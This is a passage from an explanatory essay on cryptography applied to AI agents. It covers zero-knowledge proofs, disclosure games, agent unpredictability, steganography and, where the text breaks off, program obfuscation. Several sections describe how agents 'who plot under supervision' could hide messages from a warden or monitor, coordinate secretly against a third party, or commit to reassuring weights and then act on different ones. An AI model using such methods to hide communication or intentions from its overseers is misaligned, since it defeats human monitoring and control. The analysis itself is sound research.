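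In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with aluminium and steel cubes under a cover. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the bubble counts varied randomly around the agreed number. The test clearly detected three of the four altered patterns. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a weaker signal that chance alone would produce about 1.3% of the time.

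Since an honest host's detectors all end at a number both sides knew beforehand, extra computing power cannot help the inspector recover the design. The scheme therefore doesn't rely on the hardness gap, but it does need a genuine reference warhead. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that if nobody has authenticated the reference, all the items could match each other and also match an empty container. A mistake could also reveal the design. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the preloads, which are the warhead's image in reverse.

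### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues published a zero-knowledge proof in place of their quantum circuits for breaking elliptic curves. They wanted cryptocurrency users to take their estimates seriously, but feared that publishing the circuits would help attackers. Publishing the estimates without evidence was also risky, because unfounded alarm can damage confidence in a currency.

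Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit as its input. The circuit has to add two points on the curve, a step that Shor's algorithm repeats many times. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the program simulates the circuit on 9,024 inputs and stops with an error if any answer is wrong. The program also counts the circuit's qubits and operations and checks that they stay below stated limits. Google ran it inside software that turns every step of a program into equations, then published a short proof that it had finished without an error, which lets readers learn the limits without seeing the circuit.

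In the three-colouring protocol, Bob's random choices keep Alice honest. Google could not interact with every reader, so it used Fiat-Shamir, a technique in which the prover takes those choices from the output of a scrambling function. Symbolic Software (2026) notes that Google sampled the 9,024 test inputs this way, so it could not simply select inputs that suited its circuit.

A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability about 4 in 10^40. One that failed on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, so a determined cheat could keep making small changes until a version passed. Such rare failures matter little here, since Shor's algorithm tolerates them. A bigger concern is that the proof is a type called Groth16, which itself relies on elliptic curves, so anyone with a large enough quantum computer could forge one.

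In April, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof without using a quantum computer. It exploited bugs in Google's program to produce a valid proof of a circuit that needed impossibly few resources. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand. But a proof of this kind shows only that a certain program finished, so readers also have to trust that the program checks what its makers intended.

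The secret did not last long. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, matched Google's construction in June by combining ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. The zero-knowledge proof had not leaked anything. Gidney, who found the original improvement, had expected the secret to come out within the year, partly because announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, and partly because a solution is easier to find once you know it exists. A violent adversary can also learn from a proof whom to threaten. He now thinks that researchers should publish such work openly.

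To be taken seriously, an AI agent could prove a capability in the same way, such as solving a certain class of problems quickly, without showing how. Gidney's experience suggests that rivals might soon acquire the capability too, because knowing that it exists may help them more than any other part of the secret.

### What silence reveals

When an agent can easily prove a fact, its silence also reveals information. Suppose an agent's strength is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, that it can prove this number without effort or expense, and that rivals offer more to stronger agents. An agent of strength 10 will prove it. A silent agent must then have a strength of 9 or less, so an agent of strength 9 will also prove its strength to avoid being mistaken for a weaker one. The same reasoning applies down to strength 2, so rivals can infer that a silent agent has a strength of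 1.

Economists have known this result, called unravelling, since the early 1980s. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several reasons why it can fail. One is that the rival may not know whether the agent can prove anything. If half of all agents cannot prove their strength, the rival will estimate a silent agent's strength at about 4.6, so agents who could prove a strength of 1 to 4 do best to stay silent. If only one in ten cannot, the estimate falls to about 2.9, and only agents of strength 1 or 2 still gain from silence. As the tools for proof spread, fewer agents will therefore gain from staying silent, and those who do will gain less.

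Disclosure may also be expensive or expose something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country with a strong army and a weak point in one of two places. Its rival does not know which, so a surprise attack is too risky. Inspectors assessing the army would also discover the weak point, so the country may refuse inspection. If its rival thinks the army is unlikely to be strong, the rival offers too little in negotiations and they go to war.

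A zero-knowledge proof could prevent this war if data could establish the army's strength, because the country could prove that it is strong without revealing its weak point. Such a proof would not help an agent whose secret is the fact that the other side wants to know. For example, a seller who proves the lowest price she would accept should expect to be offered that price. According to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), merely being able to disclose evidence can, in some equilibria, leave someone in this position worse off than having no evidence.

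### Disclosure on conditions

An agent might reveal its secrets if it could be sure that the other side would do the same and would not exploit what it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this as a game in which every player has private information, called its type. Each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that acts on its behalf. The device can examine the other players' devices before deciding which players to tell its own player's type and what action to take.

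They prove that an outcome can occur in equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every player, whatever its type, at least as much as that player could expect if the others hid their types from it and jointly punished it. An equilibrium here is a set of devices that no player would gain by changing alone. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off, so every efficient outcome that meets this minimum can occur in equilibrium.

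The devices that achieve this are simple. If every player submits the agreed device, each device reveals its player's type to the others and carries out the agreed action. If one player submits something else, the remaining devices reveal nothing to that player, share their players' types among themselves and punish the player who deviated.

The two agents in dispute could use such devices to disclose their evidence and divide the resource according to the true odds. Before disclosure, the agent that puts its chance of winning at 70% expects a share of 70 from the division and 60 from a fight. The other expects 60 from the division and 50 from a fight, so both agree to disclose. The evidence shows that the odds are even, and each gets 50. This is less than either expected, but more than the 40 that a fight was really worth to them.

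The theorem assumes that players can prove their types and cannot fake them, that the devices bind their owners, and that everyone has the same prior beliefs and access to a shared source of randomness. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have the transparency and ability to commit that this requires. They also show how to build approximate versions from programs that simulate one another. To stop the simulations from running forever, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A player who cheats can then gain at most (1 − ε)^−2 − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 1%.

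Even under these assumptions, efficient outcomes are possible but not guaranteed. There are usually many equilibria, and agents from different developers may insist on different ones, each considered fair by its supporters.

Rivals may not need to show each other their evidence. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) surveys blockchains and methods for computing on confidential data, including secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. The two agents could use it to learn the true odds while keeping the evidence private. An earlier draft, *Recent developments in cryptography and potential long-term consequences* (Garfinkel, 2017), discussed the possibility that cryptography would reduce people's reliance on banks, courts and other institutions. That would matter most to rivals who have no court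 they both trust. But secure multiparty computation does not check that the inputs are true, so an agent that exaggerated its evidence would get a larger share.

### What these proofs cannot establish

A zero-knowledge proof needs a claim that a computer can check, such as "this circuit uses fewer than 1,200 qubits". To prove that "this agent has no hostile intentions", the two sides would first have to agree on a program that recognises hostile intentions in an agent's data.

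The data must also be what governs the agent. An agent could commit to a set of neural network weights (the numbers that determine a network's behaviour), prove that they have some reassuring property, and then act on different ones. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise this problem for the source code that their players share. They suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code and report only what the devices decide. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. But each agent must still be convinced that the copy in the box matches the agent outside. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty with the reference warhead, and they try to solve it with seals, guards and records of custody rather than mathematics.

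An agent also cannot prove in this way that it has no other copy or plan. It can prove that a file it has committed to lacks a certain instruction, because a program can check the whole file, but no program can check files the agent never committed to. Similarly, inspectors who have confirmed ten warheads have learned nothing about an eleventh in a store they do not know about.

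## Since 1989: whether one agent can learn to predict another

An agent that cannot or will not prove its intentions still has to act, and others can watch what it does. If they could predict its next move from its past ones, they would not need to read its messages or see its plans. Whether an efficient observer can do this for every agent depends on whether one-way functions exist, which encryption with a short key also requires.

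### Simple rules that defeat every learner

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning from examples. A learner receives random examples, each marked "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule. It succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a method that marks new examples from the same source with few errors. It must do this in polynomial time for every rule of a given kind, but the method can take any form that is quick to apply.

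Kearns and Valiant (1989), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, showed that some simple-looking kinds of rule are impossible to learn in this sense if factoring is hard. These rules include formulas made of "and", "or" and "not", and shallow networks of threshold units, which are simplified neural networks. Even a learner that did only slightly better than guessing could be used to break RSA.

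Their proof treats the eavesdropper as someone trying to learn decryption from examples. In the earlier RSA example, with modulus 33 and exponent 3, anyone can encrypt 2 to get 8, 5 to get 26 and 7 to get 13. Reversed, these pairs are examples of decryption, in which 8 gives 2, 26 gives 5 and 13 gives 7. The eavesdropper can make as many as she likes, so if she could learn the decryption rule from examples, she could read everyone's messages. Kearns and Valiant point out that this is a fair test of learning, because a short rule exists and the owner of the private key uses it every day. A one-time pad would not be a fair test, because it has no short rule to find.

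For more complicated rules, one-way functions are enough to make prediction hard. They can be used to build pseudorandom functions, which look like huge tables of coin tosses to anyone without the key. Suppose an efficient learner could study 1,000 entries of such a table and then predict 60% of the others. Someone with an unknown table could train the learner on 1,000 entries and test it on 10,000 new ones. It would get about 6,000 right if the table were pseudorandom, but about 5,000, and hardly ever more than 5,200, if the table held real coin tosses. The score would therefore show which kind of table it was, which by definition no efficient algorithm can determine. Kearns and Valiant credit this result to Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali.

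An agent could make decisions this way by numbering the situations it meets, looking up the entry for each number, and doing one thing for a 0 and another for a 1. An observer who had recorded a million of its decisions would still have only a 50% chance of predicting the next one, unless he could break the function.

### Watching the steps as well as the decision

These results concern an observer who sees each situation and the final decision, but none of the steps in between. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) show how much difference those steps can make in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. They study a very simple relative of a language model, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each bit written so far by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The neuron writes a 1 if the total is at least zero and a 0 otherwise, then repeats the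 calculation with the new bit included.

Such a neuron can imitate any circuit of s threshold gates in a number of steps that grows as s^2, once the input is rewritten in a standard form. It can therefore compute a pseudorandom function, so learning to predict its final answers from earlier ones alone is hard if one-way functions exist. But a learner who also sees every intermediate bit can learn the neuron's behaviour efficiently, because each step is an example of the same rule, a weighted sum compared with zero, and it is easy to find weights that fit such examples.

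Magen and colleagues trained a similar neuron on the internal activity of an image classifier, without giving it the classifier's weights. The neuron agreed with the classifier on about 99% of test images. An agent whose decisions are unpredictable from the outside may therefore become predictable if it reveals its intermediate computations, provided that what it reveals is complete and genuine.

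### Prediction if one-way functions do not exist

If someone found an efficient way to invert every function that is easy to compute, an observer could forecast the next output of any efficient process almost as well as its past outputs allow. This follows from Impagliazzo and Luby (1989) and Impagliazzo and Levin (1990).

The observer treats the agent as a program that turns coin tosses into a series of outputs, so the outputs so far are an easily computed function of the coin tosses. He inverts this function to find coin tosses that would have produced those outputs, then runs the program forward with them to predict what comes next.

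The toy generator from the section on one-way functions shows how this works. It outputs a 1 when its current number s is above 11. After each output, it replaces s with 5^s mod 23. Suppose the observer knows everything about it except the seed, which was 20.

| Output so far | Seeds that fit | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | 13, 14, 17, 20, 21 | 60% |
| 1 1 1 0 | 17, 20 | 50% |
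| 1 1 1 0 0 | 20 | 100% |

After five bits only one seed is left, and the observer can predict everything that follows.

The observer has to choose at random among the seeds that fit. If his method of inversion always found seed 13 after the first three bits, he would be certain that a fourth 1 was coming, when the real chance was 60%. Finding a random inverse could be harder than finding any inverse, but Impagliazzo and Luby proved that both are possible if one-way functions do not exist. The observer can then draw several hundred fitting seeds and count how often each output comes next. A real generator may have 2^128 seeds, too many to list, so he needs an efficient method of inversion to make his forecast.

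Impagliazzo and Levin also covered processes whose program the observer does not know. If the program is short, the observer can treat it as part of the unknown input and look for a program and coin tosses that together explain what has been seen so far. But no method can predict coin tosses that the agent has not yet made.

### Order that appears only in hindsight

Prediction is closely related to compression, because someone who knows which outcomes are likely can give them short codes. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that a good program for predicting the next word or symbol, as language models do, is equivalent to within two bits to a good compressor that preserves alphabetical order. In such a compressor, inputs that come earlier alphabetically get earlier codes.

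If one-way functions exist, the condition about order is essential. Some data then have a perfect compressor even though every efficient predictor makes an extra error that grows in proportion to the data's length. For example, suppose a file holds a million bits of keystream followed by the 128-bit seed that produced them. A compressor can read the whole file, keep only the seed and regenerate the keystream later. An efficient predictor that reads from the beginning can only guess at each bit of the keystream, because the seed comes too late.

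An agent's conduct could be like this file. Someone who knows the seed can explain every past move, even though no efficient observer could have predicted any of them. Mazor and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if even a slightly weaker form of one-way function does not exist, because anyone with a good compressor could then build a predictor almost as good.

### An agent whose hidden state changes

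*Learning to Impersonate* (Naor and Rothblum, 2006) studies whether an observer can learn to predict an agent that, like real agents, remembers things, reacts to events and changes its plans. Alice recognises Bob by a secret they share, and Eve watches them to learn to imitate Bob so well that Alice cannot tell the difference. Each time Bob acts, he may toss coins and update a hidden state that depends on everything that has happened so far. Eve knows his program but cannot see his secret, his coin tosses or his hidden state.

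Eve succeeds if her forecast of Bob's next action is close to the forecast of someone who knows the initial secret. Before each action, she considers all the secrets that fit what she has seen. If nearly all of them lead to about the same forecast, she can use it. If the forecasts differ, Bob's next action will help her narrow down the secret. Naor and Rothblum prove that her uncertainty about the secret then falls by at least ε^2δ/32 bits on average, where ε is the forecast error she accepts and δ is the chance of failure she accepts. Her uncertainty starts at no more than the length of the secret in bits, so the forecasts cannot keep differing indefinitely.

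For a 128-bit secret, with both ε and δ at 0.1, their method needs at most about 82 million observations. It may need far fewer, because the smallest number they can prove necessary is much lower. Doubling the secret to 256 bits only doubles the upper limit, whereas each extra bit doubles the number of secrets Eve has to consider. The exponential gap therefore comes entirely from the work of interpreting the observations.

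Naor and Rothblum prove that an efficient Eve can always learn to imitate an efficient Bob from a similar number of observations if and only if one-way functions do not exist. (Strictly, this refers to functions that are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, rather than at all large ones.)

But no fixed number of observations is always enough. Bob might behave the same way for a thousand rounds whatever his secret is, and only then start to use it. Eve would predict those thousand rounds perfectly and learn nothing about the next one. She has to work out from Bob's program when she has seen enough, which she could not do if she knew only his past behaviour. Bob could also toss a coin today, remember the result and act on it tomorrow, in a way that neither Eve nor Alice can predict.

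### Matching pennies with a 128-bit seed

Some agents have a strong reason to be unpredictable. In the zero-sum game of matching pennies, Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. If they match, Rowena wins 1 from Colin, and otherwise Colin wins 1 from her. Colin can protect himself completely only by choosing heads or tails with equal probability in every round, so he needs a million random bits for a million rounds.

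Suppose that Colin has only 128 random bits for the million rounds. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) prove in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* that if Colin has on average only 1 − ε random bits per round, a Rowena with unlimited computing power can win at least ε per round. Here Colin has 0.000128 bits per round, so Rowena can win at least 0.999872 per round, a total of 999,872 out of a possible million.

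To do this, she considers all 2^128 seeds and always chooses the move that matches most of those still possible. At worst, half of them lead to heads and half to tails. She then has an even chance of winning the round, but afterwards she can rule out half of the seeds. This can happen at most 128 times before only one seed is left, and from then on she wins every round. If the seeds divide unevenly, she usually rules out fewer, but she is more likely to win the round. Hubáček and colleagues show that her higher winnings at least make up for learning less.

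The same 128 bits are enough against an efficient Rowena if one-way functions exist, as Michele Budinich and Lance Fortnow had already noted in *Repeated Matching Pennies* (2011). Colin stretches his seed into a keystream of a million bits and plays heads for each 1 and tails for each 0. If Rowena could win 0.01 per round on average, she would finish about 10,000 ahead. Against real coin tosses, she would usually finish within about 1,000 of zero and practically never 5,000 ahead. She could therefore use her winnings to tell the keystream from coin tosses, which no efficient player can do.

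If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient Rowena can predict a pseudorandom Colin and gain an advantage, even if he has only one random bit fewer than there are rounds. Hubáček and colleagues prove a similar result for almost any repeated zero-sum game in which the number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The exceptions are games in which a player has a move that is never worse than the others, and so does not need to be unpredictable.

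| Rowena's computing power | Her expected winnings over a million rounds |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | At least 999,872 |
| Efficient, if one-way functions exist | Close to 0 |
| Efficient, if they do not exist | Above 0, but possibly very little |

In the proof of the last result, Rowena plays safe until she can make one good forecast, uses it to win an advantage in a single round and then plays safe again. Her expected gain from the whole game could therefore be less than the stake for one round. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient Rowena could gain a steady amount in every round, as she can with unlimited computing power.

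### Why it is hard to keep inverting

Menuhin and Naor (2025), in *Shuffling Cards When You Are of Very Little Brain*, explain why it is harder than it looks for Rowena to do better by making a new forecast in every round. They use a game in which a dealer turns over a pack of cards one at a time and a guesser tries to name each card beforehand. With a perfectly shuffled pack of 52 cards, a guesser who remembers which cards have been turned over expects to name about 4.5 correctly.

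A dealer with little memory cannot keep track of a large pack, so its choices are easier to guess. If the pack has n cards and the dealer has m bits of memory, a guesser with unlimited computing power can expect to get at least n/(2m) right. With a million cards and 1,000 bits of memory, that is at least 500 cards, compared with about 14 for a perfect shuffle. But if one-way functions exist, the dealer can use its memory to hold a secret key and choose the cards pseudorandomly, and an efficient guesser will get only about 14.

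The key has to stay secret. Even if one-way functions exist, a guesser who could read the dealer's memory could run the dealer's program many times from the same state and name the card that came up most often. With n cards, each guess takes on the order of n^2 runs, which is far more work than dealing but still polynomial.

If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient guesser could look for random coin tosses that explain the cards so far and use them to predict the next card. But an inversion method is guaranteed to work only on the process it was designed for. Once the guesser acts on a forecast, the dealer may react to the guess, so the process now includes the guesser's own inversion method. The guesser needs a second method to invert this larger process, then a third for one larger still. Suppose each method takes the square of the time taken by the process it inverts. If the original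 process takes 1,000 steps, the first forecast takes a million steps, the second a trillion and the third 10^24.

Menuhin and Naor know of no way around this growth. They ask whether an efficient guesser could beat the limit for efficient dealers exactly when one-way functions do not exist. The question is still open, so an agent that reacts to its observer might stay fairly unpredictable over many rounds even if one-way functions do not exist.

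### Two players against a third

Secrecy can also help players coordinate against someone else. Suppose two allies repeatedly attack a fort with two gates, and the defender can guard only one gate at a time. An attack succeeds only if both allies go to the same gate and the defender is at the other. If each ally tosses a coin separately, they choose the same gate half the time, and the defender is at the other gate in half of those cases, so 25% of attacks succeed. They cannot guarantee more by choosing separately. If they share a secret coin toss, 50% of attacks succeed, but if they discuss their choice openly, the defender can stop every attack.

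In 1998 the economist Olivier Gossner showed that players who can use public-key cryptography can coordinate secretly against a third player in a repeated game, even without a private channel. In the example, the allies could agree on a key by Diffie-Hellman while the defender listened, expand it into a keystream and use each bit to choose the next gate. An efficient defender could then do no better than guess, and about half of the attacks would succeed.

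Allies who had met beforehand could share a key, so they would need only one-way functions to keep their attacks unpredictable. Allies who had never met would need public-key cryptography. If they used Diffie-Hellman, a quantum computer that broke it would let the defender predict their attacks. The defender would benefit from such a machine because the allies' secrecy doubles its losses.

### What an agent gives up by acting pseudorandomly

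The main objection to applying these results to AI agents is that they show only that some efficient agents are unpredictable, not that agents with visible goals are. The agents in the proofs are hard to predict because their behaviour depends on a secret key. An agent that delivers goods by the cheapest road is easy to predict for anyone with a map and a list of prices, however good its encryption is. Goldberg and colleagues note that the broadest learning problems are intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions, but that more restricted ones are more likely to have efficient solutions. Predicting an agent whose purpose is known is usually a more restricted problem.

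The delivery agent could use a keystream to choose its road, but this would raise its costs. Suppose one road costs 100 per trip and the other 110.

| How often it takes the cheaper road | Average extra cost per trip | How often an observer can predict the road |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 100% |
| 90% of the time | 1 | 90% |
| Half the time | 5 | 50% |

If both roads are equally good, the agent can be unpredictable without losing anything. The same is true in matching pennies against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, because heads and tails are equally good. In most decisions some options are better than others, and the bigger the difference, the more an agent loses by choosing at random. Choosing at random may also fail to hide what the observer wants to know. If both roads lead to the same warehouse, an observer who only wants to know where the goods are going does not need to predict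 the road.

An agent may also want others to be able to predict it. Hubáček and colleagues describe a game in which two players get 3 each per round if both cooperate. A player who cheats while the other cooperates gets 6, and the other loses 3. They can cooperate in every round except the last by threatening to punish cheating, because a punished player loses at least 3 in every remaining round. Cheating in the last round can't be punished, so in that round they each toss a coin to choose between two other moves and expect to get 0. Each player needs only one random bit, however long the game lasts. If they chose between those two moves at random from the beginning, they would each expect to get 0 per round instead of nearly 3. In zero-sum games, by contrast, even efficient players need either a great many random bits or a one-way function.

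The dispute over a resource worth 100 is not zero-sum either, since a fight reduces each agent's payoff by 10. An agent may want to hide how much it would accept, but it also wants its rival to predict that it will keep a settlement. It could give a rival or an ally the key to some of its decisions and keep those decisions unpredictable to everyone else. But whoever had the key could predict every decision that depended on it, and could pass the key on.

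## Since 1998: hiding that a message exists

Two allies attacking a fort can agree on a key by Diffie-Hellman while the defender listens, but only if he lets them exchange messages he cannot read. If he controls their only channel, he can shut it down as soon as he sees a ciphertext, because a ciphertext shows that its sender has a secret. Agents who plot under supervision therefore need steganography, which hides the existence of a message as well as its content.

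### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described the problem as a story about two accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden's agents carry all their letters. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery, but he insists on reading everything, so the prisoners have to hide any plan in letters that look innocent.

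*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the story to systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The host country had to be able to read every message from the monitoring equipment, to check that it contained only the agreed information, without being able to forge one. Simmons showed that the extra digits used to prove a message genuine could carry a second, hidden message. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message could be as hard as breaking the cipher. In that setting, at least, the hardness gap hides that a message exists as well as what it says.

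### Cachin's measure

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a general way to measure how well a message is hidden, by comparing the traffic that carries it with ordinary traffic. Suppose Alice normally ends 80% of her letters with "Love" and 20% with "Yours". To send Bob hidden bits, she writes "Love" for a 0 and "Yours" for a 1. She encrypts the message first, so the bits look like coin tosses and each ending now appears half the time. The warden cannot read the message, but he may notice that Alice uses "Yours" more often than before.

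Cachin measured the change by relative entropy:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

P(x) is the probability of x in ordinary traffic, Q(x) is its probability in traffic with a hidden message, and the sum covers every possible x. For one of Alice's letters, this gives 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193. The relative entropy is zero only if the two kinds of traffic have identical probabilities. If the letters are independent, their relative entropies add, so ten letters give 1.93.

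The warden can make two mistakes. He accuses an innocent writer with probability a, and misses a hidden message with probability b. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, explains that no way of examining the letters can increase the relative entropy. If it is at most ε, then whatever test the warden uses,

a ln(a/(1 − b)) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/b) ≤ ε.

Suppose the warden is willing to accuse 5% of innocent writers.

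| Letters with a hidden bit | Relative entropy | Lowest possible chance of missing the message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.93 | 11% |
| 30 | 5.78 | 0.2% |

These are limits, and a real warden may do worse. A warden who never accuses an innocent writer misses the message with probability at least e^(−ε). When ε is zero, a warden who accuses 5% of innocent writers also catches only 5% of guilty ones, which is no better than accusing writers at random.

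### What one-way functions are enough for

Like Shannon's perfect secrecy, Cachin's measure allows the observer unlimited computing power. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) considered only efficient wardens, as Goldwasser and Micali had done with eavesdroppers. In their definition, the warden can examine as many ordinary letters as he likes and can choose the hidden messages. He then receives a set of letters and must decide whether they carry those messages or are ordinary. The system is secure if every efficient warden has only a negligible advantage over guessing.

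In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions exist, provided that the hider can sample ordinary traffic exactly as it occurs. In their scheme, Alice and Bob share the key to a pseudorandom function, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible letter and changes the assignments each time. Alice drafts an ordinary letter and posts it if its assigned bit is the one she wants to send. Otherwise she writes a second draft and posts that, whatever its bit. Since the assignments are unrelated to what the letters contain, discarding a draft doesn't change the proportions of ordinary traffic. If 80% of her ordinary letters end with "Love", so do 80% of the ones she posts. If her letters vary enough, Bob gets the right bit about three times out of four, and redundancy in the message lets him correct the errors. A warden who could detect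 the message could also tell the pseudorandom function from coin tosses.

*Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) reports an error in the first published proof. That version let Alice keep drafting until the bit was right or she reached a limit, which can distort the traffic. If her letters differed only in their endings, the share ending in "Love" would fall from 80% to about 65%. The full version of the original paper replaced the construction, and the theorem stands.

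Conversely, hiding a message securely under a short key requires one-way functions, because it also conceals the message's content, which already requires them. People who share no secret key can use a similar method with a public-key cipher whose ciphertexts look like random bits.

### Sampling ordinary traffic

The sampling condition is hard to meet. Each draft must be a letter that Alice might have written at that point in the correspondence, must occur with exactly its usual probability, and must not depend on the draft she discarded. Hopper and colleagues call the source of these drafts the "weakest point" of their constructions and say that a person may be unable to supply them. Someone who has just thrown away a letter about the weather may avoid the weather in the next one, and a warden could look for such habits.

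Alice could instead take her drafts from a statistical model of her letters. The proof would then show only that the warden cannot tell her letters from the model's output, but he compares them with her real letters. If the model ends 70% of letters with "Love" and her real letters end that way at a different rate, he can detect the difference by counting, however long the key is. One-way functions guarantee that he cannot detect how she chose between drafts, but not that the drafts look ordinary.

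Ordinary traffic also has to vary. Filler gives the example of two people who send each other the digits of π, where any deviation is obvious.

Dedić and colleagues prove that even with a perfect source of drafts, a hider who can sample the traffic but knows little else about it needs on the order of 2^w drafts to hide w bits in one letter. One bit takes about two drafts, 10 bits about a thousand and 30 bits about a billion. The exponential work falls on the hider here, rather than on the breaker as it does with ciphers. Alice can avoid it by spreading 30 bits over 30 letters, which takes about 60 drafts, but then she needs an excuse to write 30 letters.

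### The square-root law

Most practical methods hide a message by making small changes to something real, such as a photograph, and rely on an imperfect model of which changes look natural. Filler wrote in 2011 that no known method for real digital images was perfectly secure. For imperfect methods, the amount someone can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the traffic.

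Suppose Alice wrongly believes that she normally uses both endings equally often. To be careful, she hides bits in only some of her letters, which she and Bob select with a shared key. These letters end with "Yours" half the time instead of 20% of the time, so ten of them contain three extra uses of "Yours" on average. The warden has to distinguish this excess from chance variation.

| Letters | Usual number ending "Yours" | Typical chance variation | Letters with a hidden bit | Average excess of "Yours" |
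|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 100 | 30 |

In 100 letters, an excess of three is easy to mistake for chance. If Alice writes a hundred times as many letters and still hides content in one in ten, the excess grows to 300, which is far too large to be chance. To keep her original level of risk, she can use only one letter in a hundred. She therefore writes a hundred times as many letters to hide ten times as much content.

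Relative entropy gives the same answer. If Alice uses a small share β of her letters, the relative entropy is about 0.28β^2 per letter, or 0.28nβ^2 for n letters. To keep this total constant, β must shrink as 1/√n, so the number of hidden bits, nβ, grows as √n. At the level of risk in the table, the number of hidden bits equals √n.

The limit applies to the whole correspondence, since the warden can keep old letters. Once Alice has hidden 100 bits in her first 10,000 letters, she can hide only about 41 more in the next 10,000.

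Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested the relationship with four detection methods and found close agreement. Filler plots the largest message possible at a fixed detector error rate against image size, on logarithmic scales. The slopes are 0.53 and 0.54, where a square root would give 0.5 and simple proportion would give 1. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved the law for traffic in which each element depends statistically only on the one before it, if the hider's changes are independent. The proof does not cover methods that coordinate their changes.

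A hider whose cipher has an exponential gap gains enormously when both sides get a thousand times more computing power, but a thousand times more traffic lets Alice hide only about 32 times as much. A longer key does not help, because the warden detects the message by counting and does not need the key. The warden still cannot read the message if Alice encrypted it before hiding it.

The law restricts conversations more than prearranged signals. At the level of risk in the example, a million letters carry about 1,000 bits, or roughly 125 characters of ordinary text. But two prisoners who agreed on a plan before their arrest may need only one bit to signal that it will happen tonight.

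### Who gains from better models

*The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) distinguishes cases by what each side knows about ordinary traffic. If the hider knows it perfectly, perfect hiding is possible and the hidden content can grow in proportion to the traffic. If Alice knew that she used "Love" exactly 80% of the time, she could in principle hide up to 0.72 bits in each ending, or about 720,000 bits in a million letters instead of 1,000. If the warden has perfect knowledge and the hider does not, the square-root law applies. Ker found a similar law for wardens whose knowledge is also imperfect.

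A better model therefore lets the hider use more letters at the same risk. If Alice thought that 25% of her letters ended with "Yours", each letter with hidden content would add only 0.05 to the expected count, instead of 0.3. She could then use about six times as many letters, but the number would still grow with the square root of her traffic unless her model were exact. A better model also helps the warden by revealing errors that he would otherwise have missed. When both models improve, the result depends on how large the hider's remaining errors are and whether the warden can measure them.

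Neither side is likely to have an exact model of photographs or human letters. But some traffic has known probabilities because a machine generates it. Many digital signatures contain random numbers, and an encrypted message that looks equally random can replace them without changing the statistics. Simmons found that such signatures could carry as much hidden information as open information. Text from language models can come close to this case, because the model calculates the probability of each possible next word as it writes.

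A warden who cannot detect hidden messages may still be able to destroy them. Hopper and colleagues note that postal censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random for this reason. They prove that hidden messages can survive if the warden may make only limited changes, but that none survive if he can replace each letter the prisoners send with a new one drawn from the same ordinary traffic. He could also require the prisoners to use printed forms, which leave less room for variation. Altering letters and requiring forms also damage honest correspondence, so how far a warden will go depends on how much he needs the letters to keep their meaning.

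## Since 2001: hiding what a readable program does

The warden in the prisoners' problem can read every letter but not the prisoners' minds. An AI agent may have less privacy, because it is a program, and a rival can insist on reading it before agreeing to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton's players, for example, examine one another's programs before disclosing their secrets. To pass such an inspection and still keep its plans secret, an agent needs obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but a reader learns little about how or why.

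The idea is as old as public-key cryptography. In 1976, before they had a public-key cipher, Diffie and Hellman suggested that a "one-way compiler" might produce one. The compiler would turn a shared-key encryption program into code that anyone could run without being able to extract the key.

### The virtual black box

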